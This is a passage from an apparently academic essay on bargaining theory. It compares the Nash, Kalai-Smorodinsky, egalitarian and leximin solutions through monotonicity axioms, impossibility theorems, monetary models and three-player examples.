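The two rules differ when there is a limit on how much player 1 can harvest. Suppose the field can't yield more than 1, so player 1's ideal payoff is 1 both before and after the fertiliser supply increases. While fertiliser is scarce, a quarter of the water produces three quarters of the full harvest, and the last quarter of the harvest takes all the remaining water. Both rules then give (0.75, 0.75), as in Example A. With more fertiliser, a third of the water is enough for a full harvest. The Nash solution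 now gives player 1 that third, and player 2 drops from 0.75 to 0.67. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution leaves both players at 0.75.

When resources grow and preferences stay fixed, individual monotonicity separates the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, but only when there are several goods and the growth leaves the other player's best possible outcome unchanged. Nobody loses from growth under either solution when there is one good, but people can lose under both when there are several. The popular claim that people can lose from a larger pie under the Nash solution but not under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is therefore wrong in both cases.

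### Restating the axiom in goods, technology or skills

If a larger feasible set doesn't reliably mean better options, we might define an improvement without mentioning the set. *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments* (Chen and Maskin, 1999) does this for two people who divide an input, such as land, and then use their shares separately. Its *technological monotonicity* requires that neither person lose if neither person's technology gets worse at any scale of production.

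Their example of how this differs from the usual axioms starts with one unit of the input. Player 1 produces *x* from a share *x*. Player 2 produces 2*x* from a share of up to one third, and ½*x* + ½ from a larger one. If they split the input evenly, player 2 gets 0.75. Then player 1 becomes twice as productive, while player 2 now produces only *x*. An even split now gives player 2 only 0.5. The feasible set on the graph has still grown, because player 1 needs half as much input to produce a given amount. Under strong monotonicity, player 2 must not lose, even though player 2's own technology has deteriorated. The egalitarian solution satisfies this requirement by raising player 2's share of the input from one third to two thirds.

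The even split satisfies technological monotonicity, because each player keeps the same half and makes more from it. It also treats identical people identically. But it can waste opportunities. If a large share is much more productive than two small ones, both players might prefer to toss a coin for the whole input. Chen and Maskin prove that once we also require Pareto optimality, the only rule left is the one that equalises utilities. The proof relies on cases in which large shares are disproportionately productive. If there is only one input and large shares have no such advantage, the even split meets all their conditions, and an arbitrator can apply it without knowing anyone's utilities.

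Chen and Maskin suggest that even their egalitarian rule may not require interpersonal comparisons. Each person could assign the number 1 to the best outcome they can conceive of under any technology, and the arbitrator could then equalise the numbers. But this procedure makes today's division depend on technologies that nobody has. It also leaves open why people who are equally far from the best outcomes they can conceive of should count as equally well treated.

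De Clippel instead restates the Kalai-Smorodinsky axiom with preferences held fixed. When the list of available outcomes gets longer but neither person's best outcome improves, neither person may end up worse off. The tariff example no longer counts as an improvement, because no new tariff has become available. De Clippel also requires that people's preferences about unavailable outcomes have no effect. With two or more goods, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is again the only one that satisfies these conditions together with the usual ones of efficiency and equal treatment.

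With one good, other rules satisfy the axioms too. De Clippel describes a rule that starts from an even chance of each player's favourite outcome and then divides further gains, measured as fractions of the ideal payoffs, in proportion to the amounts of the good in those favourite outcomes. Suppose that in Example A player 1 could get at most $20 and player 2 at most $10. The rule's outcome then moves from about (0.79, 0.64) to about (0.94, 0.72), so both players gain. The rule compares dollars, not utilities. With several goods, it would have to convert each favourite bundle into a common measure, which would require asking people about bundles that aren't on offer. The axioms thus rule out unequal fractions only where the goods have no obvious common measure, so an arbitrator dividing money has to defend equal fractions in some other way.

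Yoshihara (2005), in *Solidarity and Cooperative Bargaining Solutions*, applies the idea to people who work with unequal skills. He draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that society should compensate people for low skill but not for expensive tastes. A person who develops a taste for fine wine and now enjoys everything else half as much should not get a larger share because of it. Yoshihara therefore requires that the division of goods and work stay the same when someone's enjoyment is multiplied by a constant. For skills, he uses *skill monotonicity*, which requires that nobody lose when people's skills improve.

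No efficient rule that is based on utilities and treats equals equally can satisfy both skill monotonicity and the condition about tastes. Dropping the condition about tastes gives the egalitarian solution, but keeping it requires weakening skill monotonicity, and Yoshihara considers two ways to do so.

One version applies when the arrangement chosen under the higher skills would still be possible and efficient under the lower ones. It requires that nobody be better off under the lower skills. Because the arrangement is still efficient, everyone must then be exactly as well off as under the higher skills. This version leads to the Nash solution. The other version requires that nobody lose from an improvement in skills that leaves everyone's best attainable outcome unchanged, and it leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

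Yoshihara prefers the version that leads to the Nash solution, because he sees no ethical significance in people's best attainable outcomes staying the same. His objection is reasonable, since that condition describes an unusual situation, such as one in which everybody could already have had as much as they wanted, and it isn't clear why only people in this situation should be safe from losing. But his preferred version shares a weakness with Nash's independence axiom, which it replaces in his proof. It holds the outcome fixed when a loss of skill removes only arrangements that nobody had chosen, even though a worker who loses a valuable skill that the chosen arrangement didn't use may still be in a weaker bargaining position.

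We can say that a person's skills or resources have improved without comparing anyone's utilities. But Yoshihara's results show that utility comparisons return when we want a guarantee that no such improvement ever hurts anyone. Among the rules he studies, only those that also respond to how intensely people enjoy things, including expensive tastes, can give that guarantee.

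## Whether players should ever profit from losing options

A player who gets less because of a new option would be better off without it, and may try to get rid of it before the talks begin. In the enlarged problem of Example A, player 2 gets 0.70 under the Nash solution but would get 0.75 without the added agreements. In the enlarged problem of Example B, player 2 gets 2/3 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution but would get 1 without player 1's new option. The egalitarian solution gives player 2 no incentive to remove the new options in either example.

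### Spoiling one's own options and blocking the other player's

In Example A, player 2 can gain just by damaging their own prospects. Suppose the old compromise, worth (0.75, 0.75), is still available alongside the new agreement, worth (1, 0.7). Before the talks, player 2 promises to pay a third party a penalty worth 0.2 if the players sign the new agreement. This reduces the new agreement's value to (1, 0.5), so the Nash solution returns to the old compromise. Player 2 never pays the penalty and gets 0.75 instead of 0.7, while player 1 gets 0.75 instead of 1.

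Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the same promise would lower player 2's payoff from 0.769 to 0.75. Driesen describes individual monotonicity as the property that no bargainer can gain by destroying their own utility.

In Example B, player 2 has to interfere with what player 1 can get, perhaps by persuading a regulator to forbid the new option. Even partial success helps player 2. Capping player 1's payoff at 1.5 instead of 2 moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from (4/3, 2/3) to (1.2, 0.8).

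The axioms behind the two rules determine which agreements a player could gain from removing. Independence of irrelevant alternatives implies that removing agreements changes the Nash solution only if the agreement the players would have chosen is among them. Individual monotonicity implies that a player can gain from removing agreements under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution only if this lowers the other player's ideal payoff, and the removed agreements can be ones the players would never choose.

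Individual monotonicity therefore protects the player whose options improve, but not always the other player. Kalai thought the other player's grievance mattered too. *Bargaining and the Value of Money* (Aruoba, Rocheteau and Waller, 2007) quotes his remark that a player who loses because of new options may have "a very convincing case in threatening to break cooperation".

### Why scale invariance stands in the way

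A bargaining rule is strongly monotonic if no player ever gains from the loss of a possible agreement. The egalitarian solution is strongly monotonic, but it requires comparing players' utilities, which scale invariance rules out. Bigelow and Anbarci (1993), in *Non-dictatorial, Pareto-monotonic, cooperative bargaining*, proved that a rule must be dictatorial if it satisfies strong monotonicity, weak Pareto optimality and scale invariance, and never leaves anyone below the disagreement point. Under such a rule, one player always gets their ideal payoff and the other gets only their disagreement payoff.

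With two players, a few rectangles are enough to show why. The disagreement point is (0, 0), and we consider only agreements that give both players at least 0.

1. Suppose the players can reach every pair of payoffs up to (1, 1). By weak Pareto optimality, at least one of them gets 1. Say it is player 1, and let player 2 get *b*, which is somewhere between 0 and 1.
2. A change of units turns this square into any other rectangle. By scale invariance, if the players can reach every pair up to (*x*, *y*), player 1 gets *x* and player 2 gets *by*.
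3. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) contains the rectangle that reaches up to (1.9, 0.1), so by strong monotonicity player 1 gets at least 1.9 in the triangle. It also contains the rectangle that reaches up to (0.1, 1.9), so player 2 gets at least 1.9*b*. With ever narrower rectangles, these minimums approach 2 and 2*b*. The two payoffs can't add up to more than 2, so *b* is 0.
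4. Every other problem contains a thin rectangle almost as long as player 1's ideal payoff, so player 1 gets that payoff. The problem also fits inside a rectangle whose far corner is the ideal point. Player 2 gets nothing in that rectangle, and so gets nothing in the smaller problem either.

If the first step gives 1 to player 2, player 2 is the dictator. In the enlarged problem of Example A, the outcome is (1, 0), although player 2 could have 0.7 without player 1 getting any less. Kıbrıs also lists the gentler rule described earlier, which gives the second player whatever is left, as strongly monotonic. But in Example B, the new option changes that rule's outcome from (1, 1) to (2, 0), so player 2 would gain by blocking it.

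Gürsel Tapkı (2010), in *Decision Analysis in Competitive and Cooperative Environments*, proves a related theorem that shows the conflict geometrically. Weak Pareto optimality, strong monotonicity and continuity force a rule to follow a fixed rising path from the disagreement point until the path leaves the feasible set. Doubling one player's utility numbers tilts the egalitarian solution's 45-degree path and moves any other path that gives both players something. Only the two axes stay fixed, and a rule that follows an axis gives everything to one player.

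The conflict depends on reading the utility numbers in two ways. Under scale invariance, a square and a long rectangle are the same negotiation in different units, while under strong monotonicity they are different negotiations in the same units. Peters (1992), in *Monotonicity properties*, points out that strong monotonicity requires at least that each person use the same utility scale in every problem. Accepting this assumption removes part of the reason for treating the units as arbitrary, but fixing each person's scale does not tell us how one person's scale compares with another's.

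A rule can avoid this problem by using more information about disagreement. Gürsel Tapkı uses a model in which the disagreement payoffs depend on who ends the talks. In the 2004 negotiations to reunite Cyprus, for example, neither side wanted to be the one to walk out. Suppose that a player who walks out gets 0. If player 2 walks out, player 1 gets 2, and if player 1 walks out, player 2 gets 1. Tapkı's Cardinal Egalitarian rule starts from each player's better disagreement payoff, (2, 1), and divides further gains in proportion to the gap between each player's better and worse disagreement payoffs, here two to one. If the players have 9 units to divide, they get (6, 3). Doubling player 1's payoffs also doubles player 1's gap, so the rule selects the same agreement. Because further gains are always divided in this fixed proportion, nobody loses when the feasible set grows.

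But this rule rewards another kind of self-harm. If player 1 would get 1 instead of 0 from walking out, player 1's gap shrinks to 1 and the outcome moves to (5, 4). Player 1 would therefore gain by lowering that payoff from 1 to 0.

### Buyers who leave money at home

The incentive to limit one's own options matters in monetary economics. Aruoba and colleagues study a model in which buyers and sellers meet in pairs and bargain over a quantity and a payment. A buyer can pay only with the money they carry. Bringing more money enlarges the feasible set, because the pair can then agree on trades the buyer could not otherwise pay for.

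Suppose a seller can produce *q* kilos of coffee at a cost of $10 a kilo, and the buyer values this amount at 20√*q* dollars. The buyer's gain is 20√*q* minus the payment, and the seller's gain is the payment minus 10*q*. The total gain is largest at one kilo, which is worth $20 to the buyer and costs $10 to produce.

| Money the buyer brings | Nash: coffee traded | Nash: buyer's gain | Nash: seller's gain | Equal gains: coffee traded | Equal gains: gain of each |
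|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.25 kg | $5.00 | $2.50 | 0.17 kg | $3.28 |
| $10 | 0.59 kg | $5.35 | $4.11 | 0.54 kg | $4.64 |
| $15 | 1 kg | $5.00 | $5.00 | 1 kg | $5.00 |

Under the Nash solution, a buyer with $15 gains no more than a buyer with $5. The buyer does best by bringing about $9.28, and the players then trade only 0.54 kilos. This loses about 7% of the possible total gain, even if carrying money costs nothing. Under equal gains, the buyer's gain rises with the money they bring, up to $15, so the players trade the full kilo.

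When the buyer spends all their money, only the quantity is left to bargain over. The Nash product is then largest when

buyer's gain / seller's gain = value of a little more coffee to the buyer / its cost to the seller.

At a quarter of a kilo, a little more coffee is worth twice what it costs, so the buyer gains twice as much as the seller. At one kilo, a little more is worth only what it costs, and the two gain equally. More money therefore increases the total gain but reduces the buyer's share. Close to one kilo, the total barely grows because the extra coffee is worth little more than it costs, while the buyer's share keeps falling.

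The problem with the Nash solution is that a buyer can gain more by arriving with less money, which leaves the seller worse off. The objection isn't that it treats buyers harshly, since the buyer in the table never does worse under it than under equal gains. The pattern doesn't depend on the coffee figures. Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2021), in *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, calculate that in their version the buyer's gain under the Nash solution is 54.4 with 30 units of money, 58.2 with 60 and 51.5 with 315.

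The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't fix the problem. In the coffee example, the buyer gains $5.41 with $10 in hand, $5.16 with $15 and $5.00 with $20. The buyer can lose from having more money, despite individual monotonicity, because that money also raises the seller's highest possible gain, from $7.50 to $10 as the buyer's money doubles from $10 to $20. Aruoba and colleagues report that in their model this rule gives nearly the same results as the Nash solution, and conclude that strong monotonicity is the property that matters.

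Aruoba and colleagues also correct an earlier explanation. Lagos and Wright had found that Nash bargaining produces too little trade even when the nominal interest rate is zero, a policy known as the Friedman rule. They attributed this to a *holdup problem*, in which buyers bear the whole cost of acquiring money but share the benefit with sellers. But holding money costs nothing at a zero interest rate, so the buyer has no cost to recover. Aruoba and colleagues instead attribute the shortfall to the drop in the buyer's gain, and prove that trade reaches the efficient level at a zero interest rate under any strongly monotonic rule.

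To estimate how much this matters, they fitted the model to a century of data on money demand. At a zero interest rate, the quantity that buyers and sellers trade in pairs is 81% of the efficient quantity under the Nash solution and 100% under equal gains. Moving from stable prices to a zero interest rate is worth 0.86% of consumption under the Nash solution and 0.39% under equal gains. But the loss from 10% inflation, compared with stable prices, is almost the same under both rules, at 3.31% of consumption under the Nash solution and 3.24% under equal gains. When the interest rate is above zero, the holdup problem occurs under both rules and accounts for most of the loss.

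The choice of bargaining rule also affects policy advice. If people can choose whether to be buyers or sellers, too many may choose to be buyers, and mild inflation can correct this by making money costlier to hold. Inflation also makes each trade slightly smaller. This does almost no harm when trade is at its efficient level, so the correction can be worthwhile. Under the Nash solution, trades are already too small, so shrinking them further does significant harm and inflation is harder to justify.

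Many later models use Kalai's proportional solution, which gives the buyer a fixed share of the total gain. Under this rule, a buyer who brings more money never gains less, and economists don't have to assume that sellers can see how much money a buyer has. The fixed share also makes the models easier to solve. Duffy and colleagues' laboratory test supported the proportional solution over the Nash solution. The usual objection to comparing utilities is weaker in these models because a dollar adds the same amount to the buyer's payoff as to the seller's. The three unweighted rules differ here only because the buyer may run out of money.

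### Whether players can act on the incentive

A defender of the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can reply that players often can't destroy or hide their options. If both sides and the arbitrator know what is feasible and nobody can change it, a player who would gain from losing an option has no way to lose it. The player may still have a complaint about fairness, but the incentive to lose options doesn't strengthen it.

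Even when players can interfere, the results may not last. In Example A, the third party collects nothing if the players sign the old compromise, so it has little reason to insist on the penalty. Player 1 would gain a quarter of a unit from the new agreement and could offer the third party something to cancel player 2's promise. Like the threats discussed earlier, the promise works only if it is binding. An arbitrator who sees that a player has deliberately spoiled an agreement can also divide the gains as if that agreement were still available.

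The reply is weaker when options take effort to create. Buyers in the monetary models bring less money rather than destroying any, and an arbitrator can't tell a buyer who left cash at home from one who never had it. Similarly, a firm might decide not to develop a product, or a negotiator not to look for a compromise, because they expect the resulting bargain to leave them worse off. The other side may never learn that the product or compromise was possible.

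How much individual monotonicity helps depends on who controls the options. People usually have more control over their own prospects than over other people's, so it is valuable to prevent them from gaining by damaging their own. But a player's resources can raise the other's ideal payoff, as the buyer's cash does, and then the axiom doesn't prevent the player from gaining by giving them up. It is also sometimes easy to block the other side's options, for example when a company can object to a rival's licence.

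Equal gains removes the incentive to suppress options but creates one to understate benefits. In the tariff negotiation, a Union whose utility is 2(1 − *t*) can bring the tariff down from two thirds to one half by claiming a utility of only 1 − *t*. Such claims have no effect under a scale-invariant rule. Mizukami and Wakayama (2007) connect the two kinds of manipulation in *Implementability and the Axioms of Bargaining Theory*. They ask when a procedure for bargaining over shares of a divisible good can give each person a best strategy whatever the others do. Under some further conditions, this is possible only if the solution is efficient, strongly monotonic and scale invariant. Bigelow and Anbarci's theorem shows that few solutions have all three properties, so an arbitrator who rejects dictatorship should expect some manipulation and choose a rule according to which kind is easier to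 detect. Equal gains is a good choice when benefits are easy to verify and options are easy to conceal, as when a business with known costs and revenues can keep its plans secret.

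## Whether the criterion survives with three or more players

The theorem that uses individual monotonicity to derive the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution covers only two players. With three players, the solution can choose an outcome even when another would give some player more and no player less. Roth proved that no other rule satisfies all the axioms in that case either.

Suppose three people jointly own a car with two seats, and only player 3 can drive. A trip is worth 1 to anyone who goes and 0 to anyone who stays behind, and no one can use the car unless all three agree. Player 3 has to be on every trip, so the possible agreements are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and lotteries between them. Players can also lower their own payoffs, which economists call free disposal. Players 1 and 2 can therefore share a total of up to 1, and player 3 can get up to 1 however they split it. Each player's ideal payoff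 is 1.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives all three players the same fraction of their ideal payoffs. Players 1 and 2 can't both get more than one half, so the solution is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). But if players 1 and 2 toss a coin for the second seat, the payoffs are (1/2, 1/2, 1). Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, player 3 therefore gives up half the value of the trip with no gain to players 1 and 2.

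Roth's own version of the example has no free disposal, and the result is worse. The driver always gets as much as the other two combined, so the three fractions are equal only at (0, 0, 0). The rule therefore selects the outcome where everyone stays at home.

With two players, a lottery that includes the other player's favourite agreement can always share an unused gain between them. That doesn't work in this example, because players 1 and 2 compete only with each other and neither can use the driver's spare half.

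### Why no other rule can replace it

Roth proved that with three or more players, no bargaining rule satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and restricted monotonicity. Restricted monotonicity requires that no player lose when the feasible set grows and the ideal point stays the same.

In the car example, Pareto optimality gives player 3 a payoff of 1. Now suppose player 1 learns to drive, which adds the agreement (1, 1, 0). The players can now reach any payoffs between 0 and 1 that add up to at most 2, and the three are interchangeable. Symmetry and Pareto optimality then give each player 2/3. Every old agreement is still available and each player's ideal payoff is still 1, but player 3's payoff has dropped from 1 to 2/3.

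| Rule | Only player 3 drives | Player 1 drives too |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) |
| Nash | (1/2, 1/2, 1) | (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) |

The argument works for any larger number of players *n* if the car has *n* − 1 seats. In that case, a player whose seat was guaranteed falls from 1 to (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the loss shrinks as the group grows but never disappears.

García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar (2015) proved in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* that the conflict remains even if the rule need not be symmetric. The car example shows why. If only one player can drive, any Pareto optimal rule gives that player a payoff of 1. There are three such problems, one for each possible driver, and each lies inside the problem where everybody can drive and has the same ideal point as that problem. Restricted monotonicity would therefore guarantee each player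 a payoff of 1 when everybody can drive, but the car has only two seats.

The conflict therefore doesn't depend on treating players equally. One lopsided rule gives player 1 their ideal payoff, then gives player 2 as much as possible, and leaves the rest to player 3. Its two-person version is individually monotonic. With three players, when player 1 learns to drive, the outcome moves from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0), and player 3 loses everything.

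### Whether the driver has a complaint

Player 2's complaint in Example A was that the new agreements raised the most player 2 could get at every positive payoff player 1 could already demand. Player 3 can't make this complaint about the car. Player 3 could already get 1 alongside any payoffs that were possible for players 1 and 2. Players 1 and 2 can now get more than 1 between them by sometimes leaving player 3 behind. The feasible set has grown because the driver has lost a monopoly, and it would be odd to call that an improvement in the driver's options.

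Individual monotonicity doesn't account for this because it holds each other player's ideal payoff fixed separately, rather than what the others can achieve together. With only one other player, these are the same. With more, we could restate the axiom so that it applies only if the other players' *joint* possibilities stay the same. It would still cover cases where one player comes to benefit more from some agreements and nothing changes for the others, but it would no longer cover the driver's case.

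Roth's theorem therefore undermines the usual wording of the axiom more than the idea behind it. Someone who accepted the axiom because of Example A has no clear reason to insist on it in the case of the car.

### Keeping monotonicity and accepting waste

One way to keep restricted monotonicity is to weaken Pareto optimality so that it rules out an agreement only if another would make *everyone* better off. Roth notes that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution meets this weaker condition if players can dispose of utility.

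The two-person theorem then extends to any number of players. As before, rescale the ideal payoffs to 1 and let *t* be the payoff that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives everyone. Comparing the problem with a smaller symmetric one shows that any rule satisfying the axioms must give each player at least *t*. It can't give player 1 more than *t*, because adding an agreement worth slightly more than *t* to everyone would then make player 1 lose, as in the proof of Kalai's theorem about equal gains.

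When player 1 learns to drive, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises everybody from 1/2 to 2/3, so nobody can complain about the change. But player 3, who could already drive, gains only because the rule had previously withheld half a trip that no one else could use. An arbitrator would find it hard to explain to player 3 why that half had to be wasted to prevent a complaint player 3 might make later.

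Treutlein cites a different set of axioms for three or more players, from Karos, Muto and Rachmilevitch (2018). The set includes individual monotonicity, the mild independence axiom that Dubra used, and midpoint domination, which guarantees each of *n* players at least 1/*n* of their ideal payoff. The original result has no efficiency axiom, but Treutlein adds these axioms to a list that already contains full Pareto optimality and equal treatment of the players. Roth's theorem rules out the combined list.

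Karos and his co-authors also weakened scale invariance, and their main theorem needs at least three players. It requires that if two players' utilities are both multiplied by the same number, the ratio between those two players' payoffs stay the same, whatever happens to the third. Together with individual monotonicity, the mild independence axiom and a few standard conditions, this leaves a family of rules that make payoffs proportional to

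*a*ᵢ^*q*, with *q* at least 0,

where *a*ᵢ is a player's ideal payoff and disagreement is worth 0. The number *q* measures how much a player benefits from having a high ideal payoff. When *q* is 0, the rule is the egalitarian solution, and when *q* is 1, it is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

Suppose three players have ideal payoffs of 4, 1 and 1. Each player's favourite agreement leaves the other two with nothing, and the players can agree only on lotteries over these three agreements.

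| *q* | Rule | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Egalitarian | (0.44, 0.44, 0.44) |
| 1/2 | In between | (0.80, 0.40, 0.40) |
| 1 | Kalai-Smorodinsky | (1.33, 0.33, 0.33) |

Midpoint domination guarantees player 1 a third of 4, or 1.33, so it selects the last row. Every rule in the family satisfies individual monotonicity, so even with three players that axiom does not determine how much a high ideal payoff should count.

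Treutlein finds the axioms for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution "much more contrived" than those for the Nash solution when there are many players. The comparison is fair in one respect, since Nash's axioms extend to any number of players without adjustment. Treutlein also finds Lensberg's 1988 axiom of *multilateral stability* very appealing. It requires that if some players keep their agreed payoffs and the rest bargain again over what remains, the rest reach the same outcome as before. Lensberg proved that only the Nash solution satisfies this together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance and equal treatment. The Nash solution satisfies it because the agreement with the largest product for everyone also has the largest product for those still bargaining. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution violates the axiom in the car example, because once players 1 and 2 have settled for one half each,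 player 3 alone would take 1 instead of one half.

### Keeping efficiency and weakening monotonicity

The other option is to keep Pareto optimality and require individual monotonicity in fewer cases. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) limits it to "comparable domains". Exactly one rule satisfies this limited axiom together with Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and a version of independence that holds the ideal point fixed.

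This rule is the *lexicographic maximin solution*, or leximin for short. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, trace the underlying idea to Sen and to John Rawls, the philosopher who argued for giving priority to the worst off. With every player's gain expressed as a fraction of their ideal gain, the rule works in steps:

1. Find the agreements that make the smallest fraction as large as possible.
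2. Among these, keep the ones that make the second-smallest fraction as large as possible.
3. Continue until only one agreement is left.

With two players, leximin is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. With three, it continues from the point where that solution stops. In the car example, the first step holds players 1 and 2 at one half, and the later steps raise player 3 to 1. Goel and Krishnaswamy give a case where the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) but leximin selects (0.6, 0.6, 0.7), which is better for player 3 and no worse for the others. They also designed a procedure that leads well-informed players to the leximin outcome through a series of choices between two proposals, provided that each player's favourite agreement leaves all the others with nothing.

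Leximin violates restricted monotonicity, since player 3 falls from 1 to 2/3 when player 1 learns to drive. But it satisfies the restated axiom, under which a player cannot lose if the feasible set grows and the others' joint possibilities stay the same. Players therefore can't gain by spoiling agreements only for themselves, since doing so doesn't change the others' joint possibilities, and this guarantee is what attracts Driesen. Chen (2000), in *Individual monotonicity and the leximin solution*, also gives an axiomatic basis for leximin, and finds that individual monotonicity is much more powerful when it takes account of agreements that leave someone below the disagreement point.

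However, leximin can demand large sacrifices for tiny benefits. Go back to the car that only player 3 can drive, and suppose player 3 can now help the others at a terrible rate. Each unit that player 3 gives up adds 0.01 to the total that players 1 and 2 can share, though nobody can get more than 1. Leximin first maximises the smallest payoff, which requires all three to be equal:

2*t* = 1 + 0.01(1 − *t*), so *t* ≈ 0.5025.

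Player 3 drops from 1 to 0.5025, and players 1 and 2 gain 0.0025 each. The Nash solution stays at (1/2, 1/2, 1).

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also selects 0.5025 for everyone, and this agreement is Pareto optimal because somebody now benefits from what the driver gives up. If every player can always give up a little to benefit all the others, however inefficiently, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is Pareto optimal and coincides with leximin. The two-person theorem holds in full on such problems for any number of players. But a driver who gives up nearly half a trip so that two others can each gain a four-hundredth of one is hardly better treated than a driver whose half goes to waste. Both outcomes result from putting equal fractions ahead of everything else, and the drawback of doing so is much easier to see with a third player.

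### Two players with the same goal

Treutlein has a different objection to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, about how many people share each interest. Suppose players 1 and 2 have the same utility function, and player 3 wants something else. Without cooperation, each player produces one unit for their own goal. Players 1 and 2 benefit from each other's efforts, so the disagreement point is (2, 2, 1). Cooperation produces one more unit, which they can divide between the two goals.

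If the shared goal gets *x*, players 1 and 2 both gain *x* and player 3 gains 1 − *x*. Each player could gain at most 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires *x* = 1 − *x*. The shared goal gets one half, and the payoffs are (2.5, 2.5, 1.5). The Nash solution maximises

*x* × *x* × (1 − *x*),

which is largest at *x* = 2/3. The payoffs are then about (2.67, 2.67, 1.33). Treutlein prints player 3's payoff as 2.3, but this must be a slip, since player 3 would then gain more than the whole surplus.

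Treutlein thinks the even split between the goals is wrong. It gives players 1 and 2 less because they agree. If they had wanted different things, each would have received a third of the surplus, for a total of two thirds.

In one sense they don't get less. With three separate goals, each player gains 1/3 under either rule. When two players have the same goal, the same resources can satisfy both, and the rules distribute that advantage differently.

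| | Gain of player 1 | Gain of player 2 | Gain of player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate goals, both rules | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shared goal, Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shared goal, Nash | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

When two of the three players agree, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the resulting benefit equally among all three. The Nash solution gives all of it to the two who agree, and player 3 gets the same as if those two had disagreed. Treutlein compares the resources spent on each goal, which supports the Nash solution, but comparing what each person gains makes the even split look reasonable.

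The objection has more force in larger groups. If nine people share a goal and one person has another, the Nash solution devotes 90% of the surplus to the shared goal, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still devotes half. An arbitrator dividing a public budget between a project that serves nine people and one that serves one person would need an unusual reason to spend the same on both.

### Counting heads, and adding them

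As we saw, copies of a player add to that player's weight under the Nash solution. In *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, Kalai (1977) proved that every weighted Nash solution arises from such copying. According to *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition* (1989), some weights arise only as limits as the numbers of copies grow. A party that can pass itself off as several players therefore has a reason to do so, because it can get almost any weight it wants.

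Such copies don't affect the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so it seems to remove the temptation. But *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) argues that this notion of a copy is too restrictive, because it doesn't let copies divide a player's payoff among themselves however they choose. When they can, copies do affect the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

Suppose a company and a landowner are dividing $90,000, which both value linearly, and each gets $45,000 under either rule. The company then sends two subsidiaries to negotiate in its place, each of which must consent and takes its own share. Each of the three parties now has an ideal payoff of $90,000, and either rule gives each $30,000. The company has raised its total to $60,000 by negotiating as two parties. Dividing the dollar gains equally would have the same result.

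*Replication invariance on NTU games* (Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo, 2001) distinguishes conflictual from non-conflictual replication. The subsidiaries are a conflictual case, since a dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. Treutlein's players 1 and 2 are a non-conflictual case, since they benefit together. Splitting a player leaves the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution unchanged only in the non-conflictual case, where counting each person separately is also easiest to defend because each additional person benefits.

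By the same arithmetic, people who join forces get less. If three people divide a dollar, each gets a third. If two of them bargain as one party, that party gets half, and each member a quarter. Chae and Heidhues's *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox* shows that, under their extension of the Nash solution, forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nothing happens without everyone's consent. It can help them in other situations. For example, a worker whom the employer can easily replace has no veto to give up, and may acquire one by joining a union. So the number of parties affects bargaining power mainly by changing the number of vetoes.

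Sethi and Yoo, in *Group bargaining*, reach a similar conclusion about two groups negotiating a treaty that both must ratify. In their model, a group's total share does not depend on its size, but a group that requires a larger majority for ratification is harder to satisfy and gets more. This is a plausible prediction but a poor standard of fairness, because a group can easily raise its own threshold.

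An arbitrator doesn't have to choose between ignoring numbers and counting every head in full. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive a family of rules from axioms about consistency, invariance and monotonicity. A group of *c* members has bargaining power proportional to

*c*^*α*, with *α* at least 0.

If a group of two bargains with one person over a sum that everyone values linearly, and shares are proportional to bargaining power, the group gets 50% when *α* is 0, 59% when *α* is 0.5 and 67% when *α* is 1. The axioms don't determine *α*, so the arbitrator still has to decide how much weight to give a group's size.

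Whether a bargaining rule should give weight to the number of players depends on whether they are really separate parties and whether anyone can add more. In Treutlein's setting, nobody can increase the number of distant agents who share a goal by describing themselves differently, so there is little danger of manipulation and the objection to ignoring numbers is strongest. In commercial bargaining, where parties can create new legal entities at will, an arbitrator should decide who counts as a separate party before applying any rule.

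Individual monotonicity is compatible with either decision. An arbitrator who wants to count players 1 and 2 separately can treat them as a single party with a weight of 2/3 and apply a weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Dubra's version then gives two thirds of the surplus to the shared goal, as the Nash solution does. Because only two parties remain, the rule is also Pareto optimal and individually monotonic. This works only if players 1 and 2 want exactly the same thing. If their goals merely overlap, they are separate players again, and Roth's theorem applies.

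## What people do in bargaining experiments

Most bargaining experiments have two players and a sum of money, so they bear on the original dispute but not on the complications of adding a third player. They show which agreements people reach, while questionnaires show which agreements people call fair. Neither can establish which agreements *are* fair, because one player may have outlasted the other, and a majority can be wrong about fairness. An arbitrator should still know the results, because if most people would reject what a rule recommends, the arbitrator will need a better defence of the rule than the intuitive appeal of its axioms.

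### A dollar with a cap

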